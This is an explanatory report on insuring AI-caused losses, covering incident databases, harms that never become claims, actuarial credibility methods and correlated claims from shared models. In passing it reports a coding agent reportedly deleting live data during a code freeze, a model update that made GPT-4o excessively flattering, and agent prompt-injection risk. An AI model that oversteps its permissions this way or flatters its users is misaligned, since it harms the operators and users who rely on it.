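A program sorted 10,037 incidents from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of cyber incidents, by the types of loss in the model. All but one fitted at least one type. About 93% involved the exposure of private data or secrets, and about 27% involved disruption to operations. An incident could count under both.

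This result suggests the model has no obvious gap, though very broad categories would fit nearly everything. The percentages do not describe AI agents. The high percentage for data exposure may partly reflect American laws that require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. An insurer that used these percentages might expect agents mainly to leak data, and set aside too little money for losses from agents that delete it.

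To study the size of losses, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public events, 28 of which had a dollar figure. Those figures vary widely.

| Event | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot gives the wrong fare policy | $812 | The remedy for one customer |
| Lawyers cite court cases that an AI invented | $5,000 | A court sanction |
| Knight Capital's automated trading goes wrong | $460 million | A trading loss |
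| Delta's flights stop after a faulty CrowdStrike update | $500 million | The airline's own disputed figure |
| A cyberattack shuts down Change Healthcare's payment systems | $2.3 billion | The company's projection |

Many of these events did not involve AI agents, and the amounts are of different kinds. The events are also spread unevenly across the model's categories. Document work has only one, the $5,000 sanction, while customer support has ten.

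Xu and colleagues therefore use the events only to check whether their assumptions are plausible. The Knight Capital loss shows that an automated financial system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars, so a model that capped such losses at $1 million would be wrong. Xu and colleagues treat this loss as an extreme case, not the average. An insurer setting a policy limit could use the events in the same way.

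### Scenarios and early warning

Underwriters can also use individual entries to decide what to ask applicants. After reading the entry on the school weapons detector, for example, they might ask whether a person reviews an alarm before anyone calls the police. An insurer could also use the entry to test its policy wording, by working out whether the school's cover or the manufacturer's would pay if the student sued. Insurers can do both without knowing how often such mistakes happen.

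Insurers can also use the databases for early warning. In 2025 AIID listed an incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted live data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The PocketOS deletion, which appears in AIM, followed in April 2026. An insurer that read the first entry could have started asking customers whether their agents had permission to delete live data, and whether they kept backups that the agents could not access.

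Insurers can use changes in the mix of reported incidents to decide which risks to examine next. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can fall even as the number of reports on it grows. If reports on a theme rise from 50 out of 100 to 80 out of 200, its share drops from 50% to 40%. When a theme's share rises, underwriters should check recent claims for similar cases before changing prices.

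## Estimating the harms that never become claims

An incident database contains only the harms that somebody reported, and insurers' files probably contain even fewer. Before a harm becomes an insurance record, somebody has to notice it, trace it to an AI system and decide it is worth pursuing. The law has to allow compensation, the injured person has to claim it, somebody has to pay, and an insurer has to find out. Some harms drop out at each stage, so an analyst who wants to know how many occurred has to estimate what share gets through.

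### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law have long studied the early stages of a claim. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. A person realises that something has harmed them (naming), holds somebody responsible (blaming) and asks for a remedy (claiming). Felstiner and colleagues call each step "subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated, and incomplete".

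Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the warranty does not cover a repair, and the customer pays $80 for it. Before making a claim, the customer has to learn that the warranty did cover the repair, remember that the wrong answer came from the shop's chatbot, and decide that $80 is worth an afternoon on the phone. A company that loses money to a deepfake fraud gets through these steps more easily, especially if it is insured against the loss. Nobody would overlook a catastrophic failure of a frontier model, although investigators might need years to trace its cause.

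A person can also blame the right company without knowing that AI was involved. The shop's customer may assume an employee typed the answer. Their claim would still reach the shop, and possibly its insurer, but nobody would count it as an AI loss.

Even a customer who blames the right company may recover little money. Providers of AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), so a customer who loses money on bad advice may already have agreed to a low limit on compensation. Many of these providers are also young companies with limited funds and may be unable to pay a customer who wins a claim.

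Courts can dismiss a case before deciding whether an AI system did any damage. In *Force v. Facebook*, an American appeals court held that a federal law protecting online platforms barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. Yu and Hutson (2026) point out in *Visible to the Court* that the court never evaluated whether the algorithm had caused harm. Such a dismissal is not evidence that no loss occurred.

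### From 10,000 harms to 45 records

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harms in a year, and the following shares get through each stage. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 10,000 |
| Somebody notices it | 30% | 3,000 |
| They trace it to an AI system | 30% | 900 |
| They make a claim | 10% | 90 |
| An insurer pays and records it | 50% | 45 |

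The 10% covers three of the stages, because a person claims only if the harm is worth pursuing, the law seems to allow compensation, and they get round to filing. Insurers end up with one record for every 222 harms.

As with incident counts, more records need not mean more harm. The number of records would double to 90 if harms doubled to 20,000. But the original 10,000 harms would also produce 90 records if people noticed 60% of them, if they traced 60% of those they noticed, or if the share claimed rose from 10% to 20%, perhaps because law firms had started advertising for clients.

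Insurers could also produce 90 records by paying every claim instead of half. They can check this explanation in their own files, because they know how many claims they received and how many they paid. They can't check the earlier stages this way.

Changes at different stages can also cancel out. If harms double while new arbitration clauses in customer contracts halve the share of harms that lead to claims, insurers still have 45 records and no sign that anything has changed.

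An analyst who knew all four shares could work backwards from the records to the harms:

Harms = 45 ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50) = 10,000

The result is very sensitive to errors in the shares. Suppose insurers know that they pay half of all claims, but each of the other three shares could be from half to double the figure in the table. The same 45 records could then come from anywhere between 1,250 and 80,000 harms.

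The recorded harms are also unlikely to be typical, since people are more willing to pursue a large loss than a small one. Suppose 9,900 of the harms cost $50 each and 100 cost $10,000 each, an average of about $150. If all 45 records came from the $10,000 harms, insurers would calculate an average of $10,000. They could use that figure to price the claims they receive, but if they multiplied it by all 10,000 harms, they would estimate the total cost at $100 million instead of about $1.5 million.

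### How many negligent injuries led to claims

Researchers have measured this drop-out in medicine. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. They matched the patients' medical records with statewide data on malpractice claims (*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, 1991).

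Physicians looked for injuries in the 7,743 records that an initial screening had picked out, so the study did not rely on patients to notice them. The physicians found 1,278 injuries caused by treatment. They attributed 306 of these to negligence, and Localio and colleagues used 280 of those 306, according to a critical commentary from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank.

Localio and colleagues found that only 1.53% of the negligent injuries, or about one in 65, led to a malpractice claim. The claim rate in the invented example is of the same order, at 0.9% (90 claims from 10,000 harms).

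Localio and colleagues estimated that the whole state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims. Dividing the claims by the injuries would suggest that 13% of negligent injuries led to a claim, more than eight times the measured rate of 1.53%. This overstates the rate because most claims in the sample did not concern an injury that the study classified as negligent. If the 1.53% rate held across the state, only about 416 of the 3,570 claims came from negligent injuries.

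An insurer could make the same mistake with AI, because some customers will complain about a chatbot's correct answer or blame AI for an employee's error. The insurer therefore has to match individual claims to individual harms, as the hospital study did, instead of comparing the two totals.

The 1.53% figure depends on what the physicians counted as negligence. The Manhattan Institute objects that an injury counted as negligent if the average of two physicians' ratings was only "more likely than not". A stricter test would have left fewer negligent injuries, and the share leading to claims might have been higher. The institute also notes that 56% of all injuries caused by treatment were minor and healed completely within a month. If negligent injuries were similar, many of the patients who suffered them had little reason to sue.

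Insurers should not apply the 1.53% directly to AI. A hospital patient knows who treated them, and the hospital keeps a record that an expert can check. A job applicant rejected by software may have neither advantage, so biased screening could well have a lower claim rate. The rate for deepfake fraud is probably much higher, because a company can claim on its own crime policy without proving that anyone was negligent.

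### Harms spread thinly over many people

Diffuse harms, which are spread thinly over many people, are especially likely never to become claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, largely sets the limits of what insurers can regulate, so insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms". He writes that courts are not sensitive to many of these harms, that it is often unclear who caused them, and that the victims may be barely aware of them. His example is the decline of American newsrooms, to which online advertising and social media algorithms both contributed, and he asks who could be sued for it and for what.

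Biased screening is hard for any one victim to notice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that hiring software used by several employers was biased against applicants over 40. Suppose such software screens 10,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants who are equally qualified, and passes 20% of the younger ones but only 15% of the older ones (invented figures). An analyst can calculate that the bias screened out 500 older applicants and, if employers hire one in ten of those who pass, that about 50 of them lost jobs as a result. But nobody can tell which of the 8,500 rejected older applicants would otherwise have passed or been hired.

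Yu and Hutson compared the AI Incident Database with American federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.88% of the incidents, but the nearest legal category made up only 4.69% of the opinions (or 3.94% of all 559 opinions they collected). Intellectual property made up 28.79% of the opinions, while the closest incident category made up 0.20% of the incidents.

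This suggests that discrimination by AI seldom reaches a written federal judgment, but it does not measure how many cases never get that far. The database depends on what journalists choose to report. Yu and Hutson also searched for opinions containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", so they may have missed discrimination cases that referred only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". A case that settles early may produce no opinion.

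Small harms to consumers are easier to express in money. If a chatbot's mistake costs 200,000 customers $8 each, the total is $1.6 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $8. A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together, and 37 of the opinions in Yu and Hutson's study involved one. The company's insurer might therefore record nothing for several years and then receive a single claim for $1.6 million. If the customers had agreed to arbitration, the insurer might never receive a claim.

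People misled by AI-generated information may have no suitable law to sue under. Yu and Hutson found no clear legal counterpart for incidents of disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence, a group that made up 8.5% of the database. One case about false information did reach court because the information was delivered by automated phone calls. The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire sued over calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, partly under a law that regulates automated calls and would not have helped someone misled by an AI-written article.

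Emotional dependence on a chatbot can lead to large claims, but usually only when something terrible happens. CSIS notes that OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. A user who becomes isolated and depressed has a much weaker case. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) explains that American tort law offers few remedies for purely emotional harm. To win, a plaintiff would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved in a way no civilised community would tolerate.

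The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to the scale of emotional harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots mishandled suicidal thoughts or self-harm in at least 10,000 conversations in 2025, which gives some idea of how much harm there could be beyond the few cases that reach court. But the estimate does not include ordinary loneliness or dependence, and it counts conversations, not injuries.

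Loss of skill may never produce a claim about AI. An accountant who relies on AI for years may become worse at spotting errors without it, and the employer gets slower or poorer work as a result. If the accountant makes an expensive mistake on a day when the system is down, the client's claim will be for professional negligence, and the insurer will have no reason to connect it with AI.

Trout also argues that, for any kind of harm, a company can reduce the liability claims against it without reducing the harm, for example by destroying evidence of its own negligence. He cites research finding that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their customers' security failures. Insurers should therefore be cautious about treating a fall in claims as evidence that AI has become safer.

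### Known losses with no insurance record

Some losses are known to the people involved but not to most insurers. A company may pay a customer on condition that both keep the settlement confidential. If the company's insurer funds the settlement, that insurer has a record of it but its competitors do not. If the company pays the whole sum itself, insurers may never hear of it.

Companies also retain losses on purpose. They may choose a high deductible to lower their premium, and some large ones set up a captive, an insurance company that covers only its owner. Trout expects the largest AI firms to use captives if the government requires them to carry insurance and allows captives. He lists lighter information-sharing duties as one of their advantages. A captive could have excellent loss data that nobody else can use.

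Frontier developers may have to pay much of their largest losses from their own funds. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, while specialist AI policies offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic, which agreed to pay its copyright settlement itself, is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Analysts can find payments this large in court records and company accounts, but they will have more trouble finding the smaller payments that never become public.

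Insurers can record losses that develop slowly in the wrong year, or not at all. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, an interviewer asks about a customer who discovers that an AI system's output has been getting worse for 18 months. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy period and may exclude errors made before a set date. The insurer may also treat related claims as a single claim under an earlier policy. Several customers could therefore suffer losses while the insurer records none under the current policy.

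### What exclusions do to the data

The Insurance Services Office's January 2026 forms let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims from other people for injury, property damage and defamation. The National Law Review lists three forms, CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, and CG 35 08 applies to liability for products and completed work.

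The words "arising out of" are broad, so an insurer may be able to refuse a claim even if AI was only one of several causes. The insurer Berkley has gone further in several specialist lines with what it calls an "Absolute" exclusion, which could apply to almost any claim involving the use, development or failure of AI.

The approval rate of more than 80% that CSIS cites for AI exclusions dates from April 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

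The 2,369 figure counts filings, not insurers or policies. That is about 48 per state, and one insurer can file the same exclusion in dozens of states. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not have added it to its policies yet. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and CSIS writes that most existing business policies are still generally assumed to cover AI. For now, then, the exclusions mainly threaten future claims data.

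Suppose an insurer's 1,000 customers suffer 20 AI losses a year and claim for ten of them (invented figures). The insurer then excludes AI losses from its policies. Some customers read the exclusion and stop claiming, and the insurer refuses the claims that others still make. Its payments for AI losses fall to zero, while its customers still suffer 20 losses a year. If the insurer later wants to sell AI cover, it will have learned nothing from those years about what to charge.

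Many liability policies cover any incident that happened during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. So an insurer that adds an AI exclusion in 2027 could still be paying for AI incidents from 2026 some years afterwards, but it would learn little from them about newer systems.

An AI exclusion can also make the remaining records less accurate, because a company has good reason not to mention AI if doing so could get its claim denied. It may describe a loss as an ordinary data breach, and the insurer may pay without learning that an AI agent was involved. Bloomberg Law adds that insurers can use older exclusions, such as those for professional services or cyber incidents, to deny AI claims. If an insurer files such a denial under the older exclusion, a search of its records for AI won't find it.

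Insurers could keep some of this information by logging the AI claims they refuse, including the size of each loss. But they have little reason to investigate a loss they will not pay, and customers will not report every excluded loss. An insurer could learn more by covering AI up to a low limit. Trout notes that cyber insurers began with limited policies and many exclusions, then slowly expanded their cover.

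### What surveys and audits can estimate

A survey can find people who noticed a harm but did not claim, but it can't find those who never noticed. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* warns that many unnoticed injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded" in surveys of disputes. It adds that people who avoided a dispute or put up with the harm may be especially likely to give incomplete or inaccurate answers.

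An audit can find harms that customers missed. In another invented example, a retailer's chatbot has a million conversations in a year. Reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 against the retailer's actual policies and find six wrong answers that could have cost the customer money. That implies about 3,000 such answers a year. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1,100 to 6,500.

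The retailer can then compare the estimate with its complaints. If it received 12 refund requests about the chatbot and nine concerned real errors, about nine in 3,000 errors, or 0.3%, led to a claim. The reviewers would still need to contact some of the customers to find out how many errors caused a loss, because a person who ignored the wrong answer lost nothing.

Other gaps need different methods, and some would remain even after a good study.

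| Gap | How to estimate it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed chatbot errors | Audit a random sample of conversations | Whether each customer acted on the answer |
| Biased screening | Compare pass rates for equally qualified groups, or submit matched test applications | Which applicants lost a job |
| Harms that people noticed but did not claim for | Survey customers | Harms they have forgotten |
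| Confidential or retained losses | Survey companies anonymously | Losses they refuse to disclose |
| Excluded losses | Log refused claims and survey policyholders | Losses that nobody connected with AI |
| Emotional dependence | Follow users and similar non-users over time | What the harm is worth in money |
| Loss of skill | Test workers without AI before and after they start using it | The cost of later mistakes |
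| Degraded information | Count false articles and test what readers believe | What the public would have believed without AI |

Companies and insurers could fill the gaps in the data on chatbot errors and retained losses fairly cheaply, because they already hold the conversations and payment records. Measuring emotional dependence and loss of skill requires longer studies, and insurers would still find it difficult to set a price from the results.

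The harm from degraded information is the hardest to estimate. Researchers can show a false article to one group of readers but not another, and measure the difference in what they believe. But they can't measure the whole effect this way, because they can't compare the public with one that has lived without AI-generated information for several years.

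## Deciding whether there are enough losses

An insurer that has collected some AI losses, and allowed for those it never heard about, still has to decide how far to rely on them. Forty claims in a year might reflect the true risk or a run of bad luck. Actuaries deal with this through credibility theory, which sets how much weight the observed losses get against an earlier estimate:

New estimate = Z × observed figure + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

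Z is the credibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that the insurer gives to recent losses when setting a new rate. *Credibility*, an actuarial textbook chapter by Mahler and Dean (2001), gives the example of workers' compensation for carpenters. The current rate is $10 per $100 of payroll, but a rate based only on recent losses would be $5. If those losses have a credibility of 0.25, the new rate is $8.75. With more data, the new rate would be closer to $5.

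Credibility here means how much weight an insurer gives to data, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) quotes an actuary's warning that data with low credibility are not necessarily hard to believe. An insurer can be certain that all 40 claims happened and still give them little weight because there are so few.

### Where the figure of 1,082 comes from

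The classical method starts with the number of claims an insurer needs before it can ignore its earlier estimate altogether. That number is usually 1,082.

The derivation assumes that claims occur independently and at a steady average rate. The number of claims then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If an insurer expects n claims, the standard deviation (the typical distance between the actual number and the average) is therefore √n. As the expected number of claims rises from 100 to 10,000, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100 but falls from 10% to 1% of the expected number.

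When n is fairly large, the Poisson distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. Suppose the insurer wants a 90% chance that its observed frequency is within 5% of the true one. It then needs 1.645 standard deviations to equal 5% of n:

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Mahler and Dean accept that choosing 90% and 5% is a matter of judgement, and note that for some common uses somebody made that choice decades ago. Other choices give very different answers.

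| Chance of being close enough | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 657 | 164 | 41 | 18 |
| 90% | 1,082 | 271 | 68 | 30 |
| 95% | 1,537 | 384 | 96 | 43 |
| 99% | 2,654 | 664 | 166 | 74 |

A new AI insurer that builds a wide margin into its prices could reasonably accept an estimate within 20% of the true value, and would need only 68 claims to get it.

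American boilers exploded about 90 times a year in the 1850s, so a complete record would have passed the stricter standard of 1,082 explosions in about 12 years. Marten's British list covered more than six decades and fell just short of that number.

Actuaries often convert the standard into exposure. In Mahler and Dean's example, homeowners make 0.04 claims per house each year, so an insurer needs about 27,000 house-years to expect 1,082 claims. If one company in 100 made a claim over its chatbot each year (an invented rate), an insurer would need about 108,000 company-years.

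### Losses of different sizes

The figure of 1,082 applies only to frequency. To estimate the pure premium, an insurer also needs to know the average size of a loss, which a few very large claims can change substantially. Mahler and Dean therefore multiply the standard by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If the CV is 3, the insurer needs ten times as many claims, or about 10,800.

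Suppose, for example, that nine claims in ten cost almost nothing and the tenth accounts for nearly all the money. The CV is then 3. Because only the large claims affect the total much, the insurer needs 1,082 of them, which means collecting about 10,800 claims in all. If boiler losses had varied this much, collecting enough of them would have taken 120 years instead of 12.

Capping large losses, as insurers usually do, also reduces the number of claims an insurer needs. A policy limit likewise caps the insurer's own payments. But an insurer that ignores how much claims vary in size will be overconfident. In a life insurance example from Atkinson, data from 273 deaths should get a weight of 0.51 if the insurer is estimating the share of customers who die, but only 0.38 if it is estimating the share of insured money it pays out.

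### Using a small number of losses

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims can still use them. Under the square-root rule, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by the number needed for full credibility. For 40 claims:

Z = √(40 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.19

The rule limits how much chance variation can affect the new estimate. A frequency based on 40 claims has a standard deviation about 5.2 times as large as one based on 1,082. Multiplying the frequency by 0.19 reduces its standard deviation to the level the insurer has already decided to accept.

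Suppose an insurer expected five chatbot claims per 100 company-years but saw 40 in 500 company-years, or eight per 100 (invented figures). With a weight of 0.19 on the observed rate, its new estimate is 0.19 × 8 + 0.81 × 5, or about 5.6 per 100. The observed rate was 60% higher than expected, but the estimate rises by only about 11%.

Some rules give no weight to small amounts of data. Atkinson describes US tax regulations under which a pension plan with fewer than 100 deaths has to use the official mortality table unchanged. Plans with 100 or more can adjust it by the square-root rule, with full credibility at 1,082 deaths.

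The classical method's weak point is that it treats the earlier estimate as fully reliable. With 40 claims, that estimate still gets 81% of the weight. A pension plan has a mortality table based on a great many deaths, but an AI insurer may have only an underwriter's guess. Atkinson warns that the method can give distorted results for a new kind of cover with no credible experience behind it.

### Bühlmann's alternative

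In 1967 Hans Bühlmann published a method that sets the weight partly by how much groups of customers differ from one another. The formula is:

Z = N ÷ (N + K)

N is the amount of data, such as the number of company-years. K is the average variance within a group, which comes from chance, divided by the variance between the groups' true averages.

Mahler and Dean explain K with dice. Somebody picks one of 100 dice at random, rolls it and reports the number. Sixty of the dice have four sides, 30 have six and ten have eight. The average variance of a roll is 2.15, and the variance between the averages of the three types is 0.45. K is the first figure divided by the second, or about 4.8. One roll has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4.8), or about 0.17, as evidence about the next roll of the same die. Five rolls have a weight of about 0.51.

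The two methods can give very different estimates. Suppose the 500 company-years all came from banks, and the average across industries is still five claims per 100 company-years. If the true rates of different industries typically differ from that average by two claims per 100, K is 125 company-years (0.05 ÷ 0.02²). The banks' record then has a weight of 500 ÷ 625, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 7.4 claims per 100 instead of 5.6. If industries typically differ by only half a claim per 100, K is 2,000, the weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 5.6 again. The banks' record gets more weight when industries vary more because the average across industries is then a less reliable guide to the banks' true rate.

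An insurer should prefer the classical method when it has only its own claims and a trustworthy earlier rate. Bühlmann's method is better when the insurer has records from several comparable groups, because it can then measure how much the groups differ. Atkinson notes that Bühlmann's method can distort the estimate if the groups are not similar enough, and can perform poorly when a few losses are enormous. Insurers covering AI would therefore have to share claims data by industry before they could calculate K with much confidence.

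The choice of method can also affect premiums. Atkinson describes an example from the American Academy of Actuaries in which 5,000 policies produced only eight claims, or 1.6 per 1,000, against an official rate of 4.0. The insurer used the classical method to justify cutting its premium by 5%. The regulator used a Bayesian method, of which Bühlmann's is a simplified version, to argue for a cut of 33%.

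### Shared models and linked claims

Both calculations so far assume that claims are independent, meaning that one claim does not make another more likely. AI claims may not be independent, because many companies depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments rely on just three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). A fault in one provider's model could therefore cause large-scale accumulation, with claims from thousands of policyholders.

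In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it a week later. Any harm the update did to users would have had a single cause, however many people complained. Companies that use different models can also have losses with the same cause. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and a court ruling that expands liability could affect developers and users of many different models.

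Leung and colleagues compare a model failure with a hurricane, whose damage insurers can estimate partly from physical measurements of the storm. A faulty model update has no obvious scale of severity. Leung and colleagues rate hallucination (false output that an AI system presents as fact) as meeting all six of their insurability criteria, including independence, while dependence on a few models fails three. The two risks overlap, since one of their examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate. An insurer could therefore receive a claim over a chatbot's wrong answer without knowing whether it was an isolated mistake or the first of many.

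Trout and colleagues point to two reasons to expect less than total correlation. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups help most when a model goes offline, and less when it keeps working but gives wrong answers, because people may not realise they need to switch.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, was thinking of shared failures when he contrasted a single $400 million loss with 10,000 claims from one provider's error. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, the single loss he described came from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, and he thought even a thousand losses at once would be too many.

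How bad the second event is depends on the size of the claims as well as their number. If 10,000 companies each claimed $40,000, the total would again be $400 million. If each claimed $1 million, it would be $10 billion, and an insurer could not avoid a loss like that just by keeping each customer's limit low. Kalinich was discussing what insurers can afford to pay, but the two events are about equally useful for estimating how often AI systems fail, because each is a single failure.

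Chubb, a large insurer, also warns its customers that AI errors can repeat across transactions and that losses may become more correlated. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once. The claims it still covers should be closer to independent, so the figure of 1,082 is a better guide for such a policy than for one that covers everything.

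### What linked claims are worth

When claims are linked, Mahler and Dean multiply the standard by the ratio of the claim count's variance to its average. If faults occur independently and each produces exactly 50 claims, that ratio is 50. The insurer then needs 54,100 claims for full credibility, which would come from 1,082 separate faults.

Usually the link is weaker, because customers use a faulty model in different ways. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people in one household, whose answers tend to agree. They divide the number of interviews by a figure called the design effect:

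Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of claims in each cluster and r is the correlation between them, which ranges from 0 when the claims are unrelated to 1 when claims after the first add nothing new. Strictly, the formula applies to averages, such as the average size of a claim, but it is also a rough guide to how much insurers can learn about frequency from linked claims.

For 1,000 claims in clusters of 50 with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. Dividing 1,000 by 10.8 gives about 93, so the claims carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. This result depends heavily on the correlation.

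| Correlation within each cluster of 50 | 1,000 claims are worth | Weight under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 290 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.14 |

If 10,000 claims all come from one fault, they provide about as much information as five independent claims when the correlation between them is 0.2, and as much as one claim when it is 1. An insurer could still learn from them what such claims cost and how many customers a fault can reach, but very little about how often faults occur.

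Selling more policies may not solve the problem. Suppose every customer relies on one of three models, and claims involving the same model have a correlation of only 0.05. However many claims the insurer collects, they can't provide more information than 60 independent claims (3 ÷ 0.05), which would have a weight of 0.24. New faults would add new clusters of claims over time, but by then the oldest claims might involve models that nobody uses any more.

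To estimate r, insurers would have to record which model was involved in each claim. They could also compare the variance of their monthly claim counts with the average. If they receive 20 claims a month on average and the variance is 100, they need five times the usual number of claims. This check can be falsely reassuring, because claims will look independent until the first large shared failure. Insurers also lack good information about how much their customers depend on the same suppliers. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents rely on the three main providers, so their own figure of over 80% is only a rough guide to an insurer's portfolio.

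### Chatbot errors

Chatbot errors could reach 1,082 quickly if companies shared their refund records. In an earlier invented example, a retailer received nine valid refund requests over its chatbot in a year. About 120 such retailers would produce 1,082 a year. If requests at the same retailer tended to concern the same wrong answer, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 5 and about 600 retailers would be needed. A large trade body might be able to collect records from that many.

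Insurance claims would accumulate much more slowly. A specialist insurer with 1,000 policies and ten claims a year would need 108 years to reach 1,082 claims by itself. Ten such insurers would need about 11 years if they pooled their claims. If they accepted an estimate within 20% of the true frequency, they would have enough claims in their first year. Estimating the total cost would take ten times as many claims if claim sizes had a coefficient of variation of 3, and even more if one provider's fault caused many of the claims.

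Within a few years, insurers could therefore know roughly how often chatbots make errors, as long as they pool their records. They should be slower to trust an estimate of how much those errors cost.

### Deepfake payment fraud

The FBI received 135 complaints of AI-related business email compromise in 2025. At that rate, it would take about eight years to reach 1,082 complaints. The first year's complaints alone would get a weight of 0.35 in an estimate of frequency.

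The cost is much harder to estimate because of cases like Arup. Suppose an insurer added Arup's $25.6 million to those 135 losses. Even if the other 135 were all the same size, the insurer would need about 31,000 claims (about 230 years of complaints) to estimate the pure premium to the usual standard. With a limit of $500,000 per claim, it would need about 1,100. Both figures are too low because real losses vary more than this, but they show how much easier it is to price a policy with a low limit.

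A crime insurer that prices payment fraud as a whole has many more losses to learn from. The FBI's figures imply roughly 25,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with or without AI. That would be enough even with a CV of 4, which requires about 18,400. No single insurer sees all of those frauds, but insurers still have far more evidence on the cost of payment fraud than on the part deepfakes play in it.

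### Catastrophic failure of a frontier model

For a catastrophic failure, the same standard requires 1,082 events, and so far there have been none. If one happened every year, collecting that many would take over a thousand years. Accepting an error of 30% would reduce the number to 30 events, which is no more realistic. One failure might lead to 100,000 claims and still provide only one observation of how often such failures occur.

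Under the square-root rule, a record with no losses has a weight of zero. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that catastrophes are not common, but the rule does not use it. The price then depends entirely on the earlier estimate. The classical method assumes this estimate is reliable, but no insurer has been able to check it against even one loss from a failure of this kind.

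## Checking whether past losses still describe present systems

The credibility calculations gave a three-year-old claim the same weight as one from last week. That is reasonable for boilers, whose designs changed slowly, but a three-year-old AI claim may concern a system that nobody uses any more. An insurer therefore also has to judge how well its past losses describe the systems it covers now.

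### How losses go out of date

An AI system can change in the middle of a one-year policy. According to the timeline in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in January 2025 that Operator, its web-browsing agent, still carried some risk of prompt injection. In July it introduced confirmation controls for actions that agents take in the real world. An insurer that sold a one-year policy in January would have covered agents both before and after that change. OpenAI also released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it after a week. A claims handler who recorded only "GPT-4o" could not tell later whether a loss came from the faulty version.

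Customers can also use the same model for a new purpose. Zhu points out that a model may pose a modest risk as a drafting tool under constant human supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. An insurer with three years of claims from drafting tools would know very little about what to charge when its customers connect the model to their bank accounts.

Criminals change their methods too. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, cites a 442% increase in voice phishing, or fraud by phone call, in 2024. Insurers would have had little warning of this increase from records of fraudulent emails.

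A change in the law can increase claims even if harmful events don't become more common. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal information was stolen. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says such laws "opened the floodgates" for people to learn of these thefts and sue. An insurer that had priced data breach coverage from earlier lawsuits would have charged far too little.

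Some changes make an old failure rarer, while others introduce a new one. If both happen together, the total number of claims may not show either change. For example, a new version of an AI agent might give fewer wrong answers but have permission to do more, so claims over wrong answers could fall while claims over its actions rise.

| | Average cost | Claims a month, old version | Claims a month, new version |
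|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | $500 | 15 | 5 |
| Unauthorised actions | $20,000 | 5 | 15 |
| All claims | | 20 | 20 |
| Total monthly cost | | $107,500 | $302,500 |

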